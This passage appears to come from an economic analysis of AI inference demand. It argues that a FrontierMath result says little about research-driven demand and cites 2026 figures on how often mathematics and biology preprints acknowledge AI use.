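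This record provides very little evidence about demand driven by research. FrontierMath measures reasoning on problems with answers that a computer can check, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone has shortened a drug trial. If anything, the surprise means that laboratories will run into slow trials sooner than forecasters expected. Revenue comes mostly from other customers. If laboratories bought 5% of all inference and their purchases stayed flat while they waited for trials, a tenfold increase in everyone else's demand would still raise the total 9.55-fold, and forecasters wouldn't notice the difference from a tenfold rise.

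Scientific papers offer a more direct sign of research use. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints (papers released before peer review) acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. In biology, 17% acknowledged using language models, according to its October figures. Mathematicians can check a result without a laboratory, which may explain part of the difference, but researchers in the two fields may also differ in how often they disclose AI use. Both shares can keep rising for a while even if trials are slow, because many researchers haven't started using AI. Once most of them have, growth will depend on how much inference each project uses, and biologists whose laboratories are already at capacity may not need much more.
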